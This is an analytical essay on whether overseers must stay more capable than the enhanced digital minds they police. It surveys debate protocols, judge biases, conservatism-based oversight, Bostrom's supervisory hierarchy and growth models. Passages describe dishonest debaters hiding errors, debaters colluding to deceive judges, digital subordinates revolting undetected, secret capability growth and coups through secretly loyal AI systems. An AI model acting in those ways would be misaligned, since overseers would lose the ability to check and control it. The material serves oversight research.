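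In an interactive proof, a weak checker questions a powerful but untrustworthy prover, choosing the questions at random so that a liar can't prepare for them. A 1992 theorem, IP = PSPACE, establishes which problems this method can handle. IP is the class of problems for which a prover with unlimited computing power can convince a fast checker of a right answer but has very little chance of convincing it of a wrong one. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. The two classes are the same, so a checker can verify answers that, as far as anyone knows, it could never have worked out itself in a practical amount of time.

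Overseers would hardly need to be intelligent if all oversight were like this, but the method needs a question with an exact mathematical definition, and "Is this citizen's project dangerous?" doesn't have one. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) treat human judgement as a black box, which people can consult but can't write down as a formula. They point out that IP = PSPACE is no longer true once a calculation may consult a black box.

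Competition between provers avoids the difficulty. In a debate, a second prover earns a reward for exposing the first one's mistakes. Suppose a citizen claims that a calculation of a million steps shows his project to be harmless. He has to state what the calculation looked like halfway through. A rival then picks the half that she thinks contains an error, and he has to do the same for the midpoint of that half. After twenty rounds they are arguing about a single step, which the overseer can check without understanding the rest.

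The original 2018 proposal for AI debate assumed that both debaters had unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed versions in which the honest side needs only a little more effort than solving the problem takes, even if the dishonest side has unlimited power. The number of human judgements stays fixed however long the argument is. In the simplest version, one debater writes out all the reasoning, the other points to one step, and the judge checks only that step.

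People don't always agree about a step, so another version uses probabilities. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of an AI that reviews research on caffeine and learning and leaves out a study because it considers the study badly designed. The AI must predict what share of people would agree, say three quarters. If its opponent objects, human raters look at the study, and the first AI wins if roughly three quarters of them agree. The number of human checks grows with the square of the final answer's sensitivity to small shifts in judgement, so a conclusion ten times as sensitive needs about a hundred times as many checks.

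These guarantees require an argument that people could have checked in full, given enough time. A citizen far more intelligent than the overseers might reason in ways they could not follow in any form. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave that case open, along with the case where the judge is wrong about some questions. An overseer with a firm but mistaken idea of what counts as dangerous would give the wrong verdict even if the debate had narrowed the issue down well.

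### Arguments with errors nobody can find

Debate fails if a dishonest debater can hide his error among sub-questions that are too hard to answer. A corrupted assistant might use this tactic on a loyal overseer. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* gives an example with prime numbers. A quick test can show that a huge number isn't prime without revealing its divisors. A dishonest debater who claims that such a number is prime can split the possible divisors into ten ranges and assert separately that each range contains none. Both debaters know that one of the ten assertions is false, but neither can tell which, because no known method can practically find the divisors of a large enough number. If the critic must choose one range to attack, he will probably choose wrongly. The dishonest debater can then divide that range into ten more.

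The paper's remedy is to let the critic express doubt without locating the error. The first debater, the prover, breaks the claim into parts, and the critic, the estimator, gives a probability for each part. The prover must then choose a part where she thinks his estimate is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. In the example, he can give each range a 10% chance of containing a divisor. Whichever range she picks, his estimate is probably off by only a tenth, and her reward is proportional to his error. If she repeats the trick, the error shrinks to about a hundredth, so she gains almost nothing by being obscure.

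But the method also rejects some honest provers. It accepts a correct argument only if it is stable, meaning that small doubts about its parts cause only small doubts about the conclusion. If each part has at most a chance *ε* of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a chance *ρε* of being wrong, for some modest number *ρ*. Suppose that two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. A quarter of those favourable studies would have to be mistaken to overturn the majority, so *ρ* is 4. A long chain of delicate inferences would have a much larger *ρ* and would fail. The method would therefore refuse a citizen whose case for his project was correct but delicate, which the paper treats as an error on the side of safety.

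In July 2026 the authors corrected a mistake in the paper's main theorem that came from its definition of stability. The corrected theorem still requires the estimator to use about as much computation as the prover, or somewhat more. With debate, the overseers can therefore rely on a weak judge, but they still need an intelligent critic to argue against the citizen.

Society might find such critics among its citizens, since many of them would be close to a moving ceiling on intelligence. These critics would need a reason to be honest. Engels and colleagues warn that advanced debaters might cooperate to deceive the judge. This danger would be greatest if the critic were a copy of the person being criticised. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) studies protocols that use a single prover even when the calculation consults a black box. If these protocols work for real human judgement, overseers might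 not need a rival to the prover.

### How judges behave

The theorems assume a judge who checks one step and reports what she finds. Real judges have prior beliefs, and an overseer who knows that a citizen is more intelligent than her has an obvious reason to believe him.

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested how people evaluate an AI they believe to be right most of the time. In the first of two studies, 192 people recruited online answered questions that are hard without specialist knowledge. They could talk to a version of GPT-4 that got 75% of these questions right on its own. Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This gave no overall advantage, but it improved accuracy on the questions the model got wrong.

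In the second study, people read the model's long answers and then researched them online, some with guidance from the model. After their research, both the guided and unguided groups were more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones. This is a bad sign for oversight by investigation, because an overseer who feels reassured after investigating a citizen's plan may only have found reasons for what she already believed.

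Recchia and colleagues also reanalyzed data from a more hopeful experiment, in which people working with a model beat both people alone and the model alone. On factual questions, those who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to answer correctly. Much of the benefit may have come from people answering when they knew the answer and trusting the model when they didn't. This strategy raises scores even if people can't tell when the model is wrong, and it stops working once the model can correctly answer every question that the people can.

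Experiments from 2026 gave more mixed results. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) takes account of what judges believed beforehand. Debate helped the human judges. Among the AI judges, it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from about 85% to 79%, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

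*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) gives a plausible reason for such differences. On coding and logic problems, a critic helped a weaker judge only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge treated the criticism as a claim to verify. In two pairings that did not benefit, the judges checked much less after hearing the critic and summarised what it said as if it were testimony. One independent critique gave most of the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference. An oversight body could apply this result with little extra effort by appointing one capable critic for each case and requiring the judge to record what she checked herself.

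The best procedure may also depend on how much weaker the judge is than the models advising it. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compared debate with a format in which two models work through their disagreement step by step. The weakest judges did 6.3% better on average with the cooperative format, while stronger ones did 2.8% and 3.7% worse. These results came from one pair of advising models, and cooperation is risky if the advisers share an interest in misleading the judge.

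None of these methods has much of a record outside experiments. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI laboratory using such protocols in production. The methods can probably make up for part of an overseer's lag in intelligence, but nobody has shown that they can make up for a large lag when those being overseen are trying to deceive.

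### Weak supervisors with strong powers

Overseers don't have to win an argument with a citizen if they can simply refuse him permission. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, use this advantage to let several weak overseers restrain one stronger AI agent. The agent proposes actions and scores each by how much it wants to take it. The overseers score the same actions, along with a cautious default such as doing nothing. The system then takes the action with the highest value of

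*U* − *λΔ*

where *U* is the agent's own score, *Δ* adds up how far the overseers' scores for the action differ from their scores for the default, and *λ* sets how much their concern counts. The overseers need not understand the agent's plan or agree about what it should do. It is enough that a dangerous action looks different to them from doing nothing.

The system raises *λ* after every harmful outcome and lowers it slightly after every harmless one. If the target is one harmful outcome in twenty decisions, for example, each harmful outcome raises *λ* nineteen times as much as a harmless one lowers it. Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run rate of harm stays at or below the target, even if circumstances change in hostile ways. In their tests, weaker overseers constrained a stronger agent that had been set up to misbehave on programming tasks.

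The proof works only if the default is safe and someone notices the harm afterwards. It also limits only the average rate of harmful decisions. A body that made 10,000 decisions under a 5% target could allow 500 harmful ones, which might be tolerable for minor offences but not for mass murder. For catastrophes, the overseers would have to set the target close to zero, and they would then refuse nearly everything unfamiliar.

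Bostrom takes the idea of structural advantage much further. He imagines an institution of digital minds with one highly trained police agent for every two ordinary workers, one special police agent for every two police agents, and so on upwards. Each supervisor can record everything its subordinates say and do without being seen, and can punish, reward, pause or delete them, or revert them to an earlier state. Bostrom thinks such powers might keep the structure stable even if each level were somewhat less intelligent than the level it supervised. A few ordinary humans with root access could be at the top.

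The cost is lower than one might expect. Each layer has half the numbers of the one below, so a workforce of *N* needs

*N*/2 + *N*/4 + *N*/8 + …

supervisors, which never adds up to more than *N*. If every mind uses the same amount of computing, supervision at most doubles the bill, so the extra cost is at most 100%. Less intelligent supervisors may also be cheaper to run. If each layer's members used 20% less computing than those below them, the extra cost would fall to about 67%. With one supervisor for every three subordinates and equal computing needs, it would be 50%.

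The intelligence of the upper layers falls faster than the cost. A workforce of 1,024 needs ten layers before a single supervisor remains at the top. If each layer were 10% less capable than the one below, that supervisor would have about 35% of the workers' capability. He would also depend on a chain of reports, and if each layer had a 5% chance of passing on a false one, the chain would be accurate only about 60% of the time (these figures are again illustrative). Bostrom asks, but does not answer, whether a supervisor would also need to watch his subordinates' subordinates, and perhaps the level below them, to know that everyone was doing his job. If so, supervision will need far more time or far more supervisors, and the 100% limit no longer holds.

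Bostrom also doubts more broadly whether the hierarchy would last. Social scientists can't reliably predict revolutions among ordinary people, despite plenty of evidence about them, and they have no evidence about enhanced digital minds. Artificial agents might be easier to manage than people if their motives were simple, and a manager could copy the ones who behaved well. But they might also lack fear, remorse and attachment to friends, and reveal less through their manner. Superintelligent subordinates might even organise a revolt without communicating, if each could work out what the others would do. Even a supervisor who saw and recorded everything would then find no sign of the revolt until it began.

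He also concedes that the arrangement as first described resembles a horrible labour camp. To make it more tolerable, he would use only volunteers, house them in comfort, give them time to rest and let them leave whenever they wished. Anyone who left would go into storage, with a promise of revival in better conditions once the danger had passed. For the choice to be real, nobody could tamper with the volunteers' emotions, for instance by giving them a fear of being switched off.

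These protections suit the staff of an institution much better than the citizens of a country. Citizens can't opt out of being policed the way a worker can resign, since offenders would be the first to do so. If a society let its overseers watch every citizen unseen and delete any of them, the overseers might well not need to be more intelligent than the citizens. But that society would have taken away more freedom than a fixed cap does, since a cap leaves people's thoughts private.

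### Which tasks need a lead

The overseers' duties make different demands, and *k* need not be the same for all of them.

| Task | What the overseers mainly need |
|---|---|
| Measuring how much hardware a citizen's mind uses | Access to the machines |
| Pausing someone who has broken a rule | Control of the machines |
| Checking a completed proof or calculation | A sound procedure |
| Judging a disputed claim about a project | A sound procedure and an honest critic about as capable as the citizen |
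| Noticing a plan that nobody has disclosed | A lead, or very intrusive access |
| Finding weaknesses in defences before an attacker does | A lead in that particular skill |

Overseers don't have to be more intelligent than a citizen to measure his hardware, just as someone reading an electricity meter doesn't have to be cleverer than the householder. Proofs and disputed claims need more care, but the citizen has at least put his case to the overseers, and they can demand that he state it in a form they can check. If he won't, they can refuse permission.

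Concealed plans are harder to oversee, and the moving ceiling's assumption is strongest for them. Debate can only help with a question that somebody has thought to ask. If a citizen hides a weapon inside an ordinary research project, the overseers have to suspect it before any procedure can begin, and an overseer who can't imagine the weapon may examine the evidence and see only research. Full access to the citizen's thoughts might reveal his intention even to a less intelligent observer, but a far more intelligent mind could be hard to read, and most people would find the intrusion intolerable.

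Persuasion falls in between. In *LLM Wardens* (2026), an ordinary AI model watched conversations in which another model was trying to manipulate someone, and privately advised the target. The adviser could not block messages or see the manipulator's private reasoning, but it reduced the manipulator's success considerably. Overseers could use such advisers without being better persuaders than the citizens they deal with. It is unknown how well the advisers would work against a much more capable manipulator.

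A body with good access and procedures could therefore let citizens surpass it in mathematics, science or art while it kept a lead in a few dangerous skills. The ceiling would apply only to those skills, and most citizens might seldom notice it. But the lead in computer security would have to be especially reliable, because the overseers' access depends on it. A citizen better than the overseers at breaking into systems could falsify the meter, disable the pause button and read the critic's notes before the debate.

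## Would the overseers' lead last?

Overseers who are ahead today can fall behind simply by upgrading late. Suppose, as an illustration, that citizens' capability doubles every four months and the overseers receive each improvement twelve months after the citizens do. Citizens double three times in those twelve months, so the overseers are eight times behind, and they stay eight times behind for as long as the delay lasts. If *d* is the delay and *T* the doubling time, the overseers lag by a factor of

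2^(*d*/*T*)

Cutting the delay to four months would reduce the lag to a factor of two. But if citizens began doubling every two months and the delay stayed at twelve months, the factor would rise to 64. Overseers enhanced on a fixed timetable therefore fall further behind as growth speeds up. Many human regulators take longer than a year to respond to new developments.

By the same formula, if the overseers are 1.25 times as capable as citizens whose capability doubles every four months, the citizens will reach the overseers' present level in about 39 days. That is hardly enough time for the long trial that each enhancement needs under Bostrom's staged upgrades. So the overseers-first version has to slow the citizens' enhancement to the pace of the trials.

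### Three ways of growing

More capable minds may also be better at finding further enhancements, so being ahead could affect how fast a mind grows. Suppose the overseers start 10% ahead, at 1.1 against the leading citizen's 1.0, and both grow only through their own efforts and follow the same growth law. The table shows the results under three possible laws, again as an illustration and in arbitrary units of time.

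| Growth rate | Time | Overseers | Citizen | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square root of capability (diminishing returns) | 10 | 36.6 | 36.0 | 1.02 |
| Proportional to capability | 10 | 24,229 | 22,026 | 1.1 |
| Square of capability (increasing returns) | 0.8 | 9.2 | 5 | 1.8 |
| Square of capability (increasing returns) | 0.9 | 110 | 10 | 11 |

Under increasing returns, the overseers' capability becomes infinite shortly after time 0.9. That can't happen, so the law is only a guide until something else slows them down.

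In every row, the overseers follow the same path as the citizen and stay about a tenth of a unit of time ahead, but the advantage in capability this gives them changes. With diminishing returns, they are soon only a few per cent more capable than the citizen, while with increasing returns they are eventually eleven times as capable.

The answer also depends on how one measures the lead. Under diminishing returns, the ratio between the two scores shrinks, but the difference grows from 0.1 to about 0.6. If capability worked like a chess rating, where only the difference matters, the overseers would be getting safer.

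The ratio of the overseers' capability to the citizens' stays constant only if both grow at exactly the same rate. Overseers who test every upgrade will probably grow more slowly. If they grew a tenth more slowly than the citizens, their 10% lead would be gone by the time the citizens had become 2.6 times as capable. Without a rule to hold it steady, the lead will probably either shrink until oversight fails or grow until nobody can check the overseers.

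### Could a leader outgrow everyone else?

Tom Davidson considers the runaway case for countries in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). If the American economy is eight times the size of Britain's and both grow at the same exponential rate, that ratio stays the same. But once AI can do all work, a country could use its output to build more AI labour, which would produce more output, and growth might keep accelerating. In Davidson's model, which uses the same equation as the increasing-returns law, the largest economy eventually produces nearly everything. He notes that most economists don't expect AI to accelerate growth that much.

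His first objection is that countries trade. A country with a quarter of the world's output can't outgrow the other three quarters if they trade with one another, so a would-be leader needs more than half. Overseers face the same problem if citizens pool their research. Two citizens at 1.0, if their capabilities simply added up, would start at 2.0 against the overseers' 1.1. Under increasing returns, they would reach 20 while the overseers were still at 2.2. The overseers therefore need a lead over any group of citizens likely to work together, not just over each individual.

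Davidson finds another objection more convincing, which is that followers can buy, steal or reverse-engineer technologies the leader had to discover. Even the announcement of OpenAI's o1 model, which included a graph of how its performance improved with more computing, made similar systems much easier to build. He tentatively concludes that the leading AI country probably could outgrow the world, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading.

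Copying would help keep an oversight body's lead within bounds. In the overseers-first version, the lead can't grow without limit unless the overseers stop sharing. In the pursuit version, the overseers could copy the citizens, which would make catching up easier than the three laws suggest. But they can't copy an invention they don't know about. Leaks may also become rarer once small groups of software minds do most of the research, since fewer people would have anything to leak.

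### What AI research suggests about returns

Nobody can yet measure how digital persons would grow. The nearest evidence comes from companies that use AI to improve AI. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, model a loop in which better algorithms make AI systems more capable, and more capable systems help to find better algorithms. If a 1% improvement in algorithms raises the pace of further improvement by less than 1%, with the number of researchers and computers held constant, the growth rate gradually falls toward zero. At exactly 1%, growth is exponential, and above 1% the growth rate keeps rising. The three laws in the table correspond to 0.5%, 1% and 2%.

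In traditional industries, from farming to semiconductors, the figure is well below 1%, and steady progress has needed ever more researchers. AI might differ because the product helps with the research. Cunningham and colleagues reduce the question to whether a product of three numbers exceeds one:

return to research × gain in research from capability × gain in capability from better algorithms

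They put the return to research at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and the main research inputs each roughly tripled every year. They estimate the gain in capability at 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI systems into one score. For growth to keep accelerating on its own, each extra point would therefore have to make AI research at least 15% more productive.

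The actual figure seems to be lower. Engineers at the AI company Anthropic reported that its Claude models made them four times as productive, after the models had gained 16 points. That is a productivity gain of about 9% per point, though Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' estimate is very likely too high. These numbers give a product of a little under 0.6, so returns would be diminishing and a small lead would tend to shrink.

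But this is a weak basis for designing an institution. The return to research comes from older data, and Cunningham and colleagues say the gain from each point has been rising. They cite OpenAI's report that the share of its research computing used for internal AI coding grew a hundredfold in six months. Two of them work at METR, which measures what advanced AI systems can do. In a METR note (2026), they call the calibration a very loose first draft and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

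Other evidence suggests diminishing returns. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare AI agents to robots that pick the low-hanging fruit. One test case is a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, in which 82 improvements had made training 33 times faster. According to The Decoder, METR estimated that each further 1% improvement had taken about 16 hours of human work, most of it spent on ideas that failed, and AI agents had made only small contributions.

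Bottlenecks could also slow the loop. If half of a calculation's time goes to a step that AI can't improve, making the other half instant only doubles the speed. Research may need more computers for experiments, however clever the researchers become. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tries to estimate how far extra thinking can replace extra computing, using data from four AI laboratories. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

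If AI improves some algorithms much faster than others, progress may come in spurts, each ending when the slower-improving algorithms limit further gains. An oversight body's lead would then widen in some periods and shrink in others. A required lead that worked well for twenty years might fail in the twenty-first because the growth law had changed.

Some skills may also grow faster than others. Cunningham and colleagues expect acceleration first in work that is easy to check automatically, such as software and mathematics, while messier skills lag behind. Hacking is probably closer to the first group, since an attacker quickly learns whether an attempt worked. The overseers' lead could therefore be least stable in computer security, where they most need it.

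### Keeping the lead within two limits

The moving ceiling, *C* = *O*/*k*, sets only a lower limit on the lead. If the overseers keep upgrading and citizens don't, nothing in the formula stops the lead from growing. A stable scheme also needs an upper limit, so that reviewers, critics and rivals can still tell whether the overseers are doing their job. If *M* is the measured capability of the leading citizen, the rule becomes

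*k*₁ ≤ *O*/*M* ≤ *k*₂

where *k*₁ is the smallest lead that protects citizens from one another and *k*₂ is the largest that still lets others check the overseers.

Suppose *k*₁ is 1.25 and *k*₂ is 1.6, and the overseers score 100 and the leading citizen 80. The lead is at its minimum, so the citizen must wait. The overseers may rise to 128, in several small steps or all at once, but must then stop. Once their colleagues have cleared them, the ceiling on citizens rises to about 102. When the leading citizen reaches that ceiling, the overseers may start again. Each round makes both sides 28% more capable, so capability doubles in about three rounds.

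If no citizen wants to grow, the overseers stop growing too, and they have less reason to grow when the people they watch aren't growing. But they would still need some way to respond to threats from outside the society, and any emergency exception to the upper limit would be tempting to abuse. A runaway lead would also put the overseers beyond political control, so society has to enforce the limit before the lead gets that large.

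It is quite possible that no pair of limits would work. If the overseers needed a lead of at least 1.5 to stop attacks on computers, but outsiders could no longer check them above 1.3, every lead would be too small or too large. Better procedures might reduce the lead the overseers need, and better critics might let society tolerate a larger one. Separate limits for each dangerous skill would also help, because outsiders could still check the overseers' reasoning in areas where the overseers had no lead. If none of this produced a safe range, the case for a fixed cap would be much stronger.

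### Speed limits

Limits on the lead also require a limit on how fast capability grows. If capability doubled every week, the ratio could pass through the whole safe range before anyone finished a test. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to control the time between upgrades in particular.

His model compares how much a small gain in research ability adds to later research with how much harder that research has become. If the ratio of the two, *R*, is above one, gains grow from one development cycle to the next, and if it is below one they fade. More money or hardware speeds up progress but doesn't by itself change *R*. However intense the research, small gains can't multiply faster than the rate

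ln *R* / *τ*

where *τ* is the time an improvement takes to come back as better research. If *R* is 2, an advantage can double at most once per cycle. With a six-month cycle that means at most twice a year, and with a compulsory two-year cycle at most once every two years. A society that capped research budgets but let cycles shrink to a week would have left out the more dependable control.

Burtsev's model also suggests that overseers could easily impose a speed limit too late. As *R* rises past one, amplification starts slowly and looks like ordinary progress, so overseers who watched only how fast capability was rising might miss the change. They should also measure whether each enhancement makes the next one easier to find.

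A speed limit on individuals can fail as well, because citizens who share discoveries may accelerate together when none of them could do so alone. If two citizens' gains each have an *R* of 0.7 within their own research, and also feed the other's research with a strength of 0.4, their combined *R* is 1.1. In one of Burtsev's scenarios, research groups that share openly move from human-level AI to superintelligence in 2.8 years, compared with 6.1 years for closed laboratories that put in more effort. He chose these parameters to show how the model works, so the figures aren't forecasts, but they are still a reason for the rules to cover the release of research as well as each citizen's upgrades.

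A society that slows its growth for safety may also fall behind a less careful neighbour. Suppose two societies start equally capable under increasing returns, and one halves its growth rate for safety. When the faster one has become ten times as capable as it was at the start, the slower one has not quite doubled its capability. Cunningham and colleagues make a similar point about AI companies and governments, where small differences in technical skill could turn into large differences in power. Speed limits are therefore much safer if they cover everyone who could become a serious threat. A society that can't arrange this has to weigh the risk of bad upgrades against the risk of conquest.

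### Failures that add up

Even a lead that stays within its limits needs repeated upgrades, and each one could go wrong. Engels and colleagues, whose games measured how capability affects oversight, also give a formula for the risk over time. If each attempt to oversee a stronger system fails with probability *p*, and any failure means permanent loss of control, the chance of still being in control after *n* attempts is

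(1 − *p*)^*n*

They call the time until this chance falls to one half the control half-life. Counted in attempts, it is

ln(1/2) / ln(1 − *p*)

If each upgrade cycle carries a 1% risk that the overseers lose control, the chance that they are still in control falls to half after about 69 cycles. That is roughly 34 years with six-month cycles and less than six years with monthly ones. After 200 cycles the chance would be 13%.

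Slower cycles postpone failure, but they make a given amount of growth safer only if the extra time lowers the risk of each upgrade. Bostrom's advice to take small steps has a similar limitation. If every step carries a 1% risk, doubling capability in eight steps of 10% carries a total risk of about 8%, while doing it in 35 steps of 2% carries about 30%. The smaller steps are safer overall only if each carries less than about a quarter of the risk of a larger one, which may well be true, though nobody has measured it.

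The formula assumes that the risk never changes and that no failure can be undone. If the body could detect four out of five corrupt upgrades and revert them in time, the risk of permanent failure would fall to 0.2% per cycle and the half-life would rise to about 346 cycles. If instead the first upgrade carried a 1% risk and each later one carried half the risk of the one before, the total risk would stay below 2% forever. So the lead could last indefinitely, but only if the overseers' ability to upgrade themselves safely grew faster than the difficulty of the upgrades.

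A fixed cap avoids this risk because nobody has to enhance the overseers again, but someone could still break the cap in any year.

### Enhancement in secret

Every rule so far relies on measured capability. If a citizen's official score is 80 and the overseers score 100, the lead appears to be 1.25. But if the citizen has secretly grown to 110, the overseers are behind, and the authority may keep approving other citizens' upgrades based on a lead that doesn't exist.

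Inspecting hardware would catch some secret enhancement, since a much larger mind normally needs more computing power. Better algorithms are harder to detect. Cunningham and colleagues note that the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. A citizen who privately made even a small part of that progress could become much more capable without using more computing power.

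His gains from this may be limited. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that much algorithmic progress in AI has worked best on large systems. In an extreme version of their model, improved algorithms stop raising capability once there isn't enough computing power to make use of them. If digital minds were similar, controlling hardware would also reduce, but not eliminate, the benefit of secret algorithms.

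The overseers can allow for hidden growth by requiring a larger measured lead. If inspections can rule out hidden growth of more than 30%, a true lead of 1.25 requires a measured lead of about 1.63. With the overseers at 100, the ceiling on citizens falls from 80 to about 62. Honest citizens would be held to this lower ceiling because others might cheat, and better inspection would let them grow further. The larger measured lead might also exceed the upper limit, leaving no safe range.

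How much one successful cheat matters depends on the growth law. Suppose a citizen secretly starts at 1.2, just above the overseers' 1.1. With diminishing returns, his advantage fades and the overseers have time to find him, but with increasing returns, he reaches 30 by time 0.8, when the overseers are at about 9. Overseers who can't rule out increasing returns therefore have to check for quite small violations.

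A citizen with a brief, hidden lead over the overseers might not wait for it to grow. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a 2025 interview, Davidson thinks the most obvious way for a political leader to use exclusive access to very capable AI is to get advice on placing AI systems loyal to the leader throughout the government and the armed forces. If 10% of these systems were secretly loyal and the other 90% did nothing in a crisis, that could be enough for a coup. The citizen might similarly use his lead to plant loyal tools inside the oversight body, and would keep their help after the overseers had overtaken him.

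Overseers could enhance themselves in secret too, and they control the instruments that would detect it. So someone outside the oversight body would have to measure the overseers' capability. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* predicts that securing and monitoring AI systems will become much more important if those systems can build their own successors. The same applies to overseers who help design their own upgrades.

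### Would physical limits end the race?

A hopeful reply is that nobody's intelligence can grow forever. Minds need energy, cooling and machines, and better algorithms may get only so much out of those resources. If everyone eventually reaches the same limit, the overseers need to stay ahead only until then.

Burtsev's model shows how this might happen within one approach to research. As capability nears the limit, each further gain gets harder, *R* falls below one and acceleration stops. Stronger feedback brings everyone to the limit sooner but doesn't raise it. In his scenarios, the interval between human-level AI and superintelligence ranges from 72 years with no feedback to less than six months with very strong feedback. He also warns that a scientific breakthrough could raise the limit and start another period of rapid growth, so a plateau might be temporary.

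Physical construction could slow the race long before that. Burtsev supposes, for illustration, that superintelligence needs a hundred times as much computing power as human-level AI and that capacity grows at a continuous rate of 25% a year. A society with just enough for human-level AI would then need about 18 years to build the rest. Large power stations and data centres are hard to hide, so overseers would have time to prepare and sites to inspect.

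If overseers and citizens all reached the same maximum intelligence, the overseers would lose their individual lead, and oversight would depend on numbers, procedures and control of the machines. To preserve that lead, society would have to keep citizens below the maximum. Suppose overseers could never score more than 1,000 and had to score at least 1.25 times as high as citizens. The ceiling on citizens would rise to 800 and stay there, becoming a fixed cap.

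## Have real overseers kept pace with those they oversee?

No government has been able to enhance its regulators' minds, so there is no direct historical test of the moving ceiling. But governments have often tried to keep overseers level with something that was growing fast, such as a banking industry, a stock market or a rival's fleet. Several of these overseers fell behind, and a lack of intelligence was seldom the main reason. They couldn't match private salaries, lacked the right records, lost in court or found the cost too high, and enhancement alone would not have solved those problems. These cases aren't a fair sample, since a regulator that fails in public is studied far more than one that quietly does its job.

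### Why bank supervisors lose their best people

Many people believe that bank regulators are less able than the bankers they supervise. Bond and Glode (2014), in *The Labor Market for Bankers and Regulators*, start from this belief and offer an explanation that doesn't depend on governments being stingy.

In their model, workers have either high or low skill, and skill is simply the chance of succeeding at a task. A worker of a given skill has the same chance, *q*, in either job. For a banker, success means a project that earns the bank a profit *p*, and competition between banks drives his expected pay up to *qp*. For a regulator, success means finding out whether a particular banker has misbehaved. Regulators also get some satisfaction from the work itself, worth *Δ*, which might come from public spirit or a taste for power. Bankers have occasional chances to cheat, worth *φ* on average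 after allowing for penalties. To attract a worker, the regulator must therefore pay at least

*qp* − (*Δ* − *φ*)

In an example from Bond and Glode, high-skill workers succeed two thirds of the time and low-skill workers one third, a successful project earns 300, and the net benefit of being a regulator is 50. Banks pay high-skill workers 200 and low-skill workers 100, so the regulator has to pay them 150 and 50. A high-skill worker is twice as productive as a low-skill one but costs the regulator three times as much. With a budget of 600, the regulator could hire four high-skill investigators, who would produce about 2.7 useful reports in total, or twelve low-skill ones, who would produce four.

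The attraction of working for a regulator acts like a fixed discount on wages, so it is a larger share of a low-skill worker's pay. A sensible regulator therefore hires less able workers first, and hires more able ones only if it runs out of low-skill applicants and still has money left. This is true even if the regulator is richer than the banks.

A boom makes things worse. Suppose a successful project now earns 600, with everything else unchanged. Banks pay high-skill workers 400 and low-skill workers 200, and the regulator must offer 350 and 150. Its budget of 600 now pays for only four low-skill investigators, who produce 1.3 useful reports, a third of the previous number. There are also more bankers to investigate. If the regulator employs both kinds of worker, the most skilled leave first, because they were only just willing to stay, while their low-skill colleagues strictly preferred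 the job.

The decline can also reinforce itself. Weak enforcement makes cheating more profitable, which makes banking more attractive and forces the regulator to offer higher wages. The regulator can then afford fewer staff, and enforcement weakens further. Bond and Glode point out that two countries with similar budgets could end up with very different amounts of misconduct, and that a small budget cut could have a large effect.

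The evidence on pay fits this account fairly well. Philippon and Reshef (2012), in *Wages and Human Capital in the U.S. Finance Industry*, found that until 1990 people in American finance earned about as much as similarly educated people in other industries, but by 2006 they earned 50% more. In 1980, top executives in finance earned 10 times as much as the highest-paid regulators who were not political appointees. By 2005 they earned over 60 times as much, or 40 times without bonuses.

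Philippon and Reshef conclude that regulators could not possibly have attracted and kept highly skilled financial workers. That is probably too strong, since some people will take a large pay cut for work they believe in. The comparison is also between chief executives and senior officials, so it is weak evidence about the junior staff who do most of the examining. Pay is an imperfect measure of ability, because changes in the risk of finance careers could account for about half of the rise in the average pay premium.

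Liberty Street Economics (2015), a blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, reported that more workers moved into American bank regulation when the economy was doing badly, as one would expect if booms draw them away. The data did not support the popular suspicion that regulators go easy on banks in return for later jobs, and the researchers thought "regulatory schooling" might explain the career moves better. Bond and Glode describe a similar process in an extension of their model, where some people start in regulation to build their skills and the most successful leave for banking in mid-career.

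Financial firms seem to value regulatory experience. According to *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators* (2017), the number of top executives with this experience per firm rose by 24% between 2001 and 2015. Firms' share prices also rose by an average of 0.6%, relative to their industry, on the day they announced such a hire. Investors may have been pricing in expertise or influence, but we can't tell which from these figures.

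### Would digital overseers have the same problem?

An oversight body made of software minds could avoid part of this problem. If one excellent investigator agreed to be copied, the body could have a hundred without bidding for the other ninety-nine. But the copies would need hardware, and its price would rise if citizens began spending much more on their own minds. If the price doubled and the overseers' budget stayed fixed, they could run only half as many minds, or the same number at half the speed. Their budget would have to rise with citizens' spending, not just with inflation.

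Overseers could also leave. In the overseers-first version, one who resigned after receiving an enhancement that citizens were still waiting for would take part of the lead with him and have something very valuable to sell. The body could keep a copy of him if he agreed, but a copy that shared his reasons for leaving would probably want to leave too. Reverting him to his earlier state when he left would protect the lead but erase years of his life. A long notice period without further upgrades would be kinder, and might be enough if the enhancement were due for general release by the time he left.

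Another of Bond and Glode's results seems to favour weaker overseers. They show that, for a given regulatory budget, no planner could reassign workers to make someone better off without harming anyone else. But their model assumes that investigators' contributions add up, so two mediocre investigators can replace one who is twice as good. That assumption suits routine inspection but not the search for a well-concealed plan that only a very intelligent overseer would recognise, since a thousand less intelligent ones might all read the evidence and miss it.

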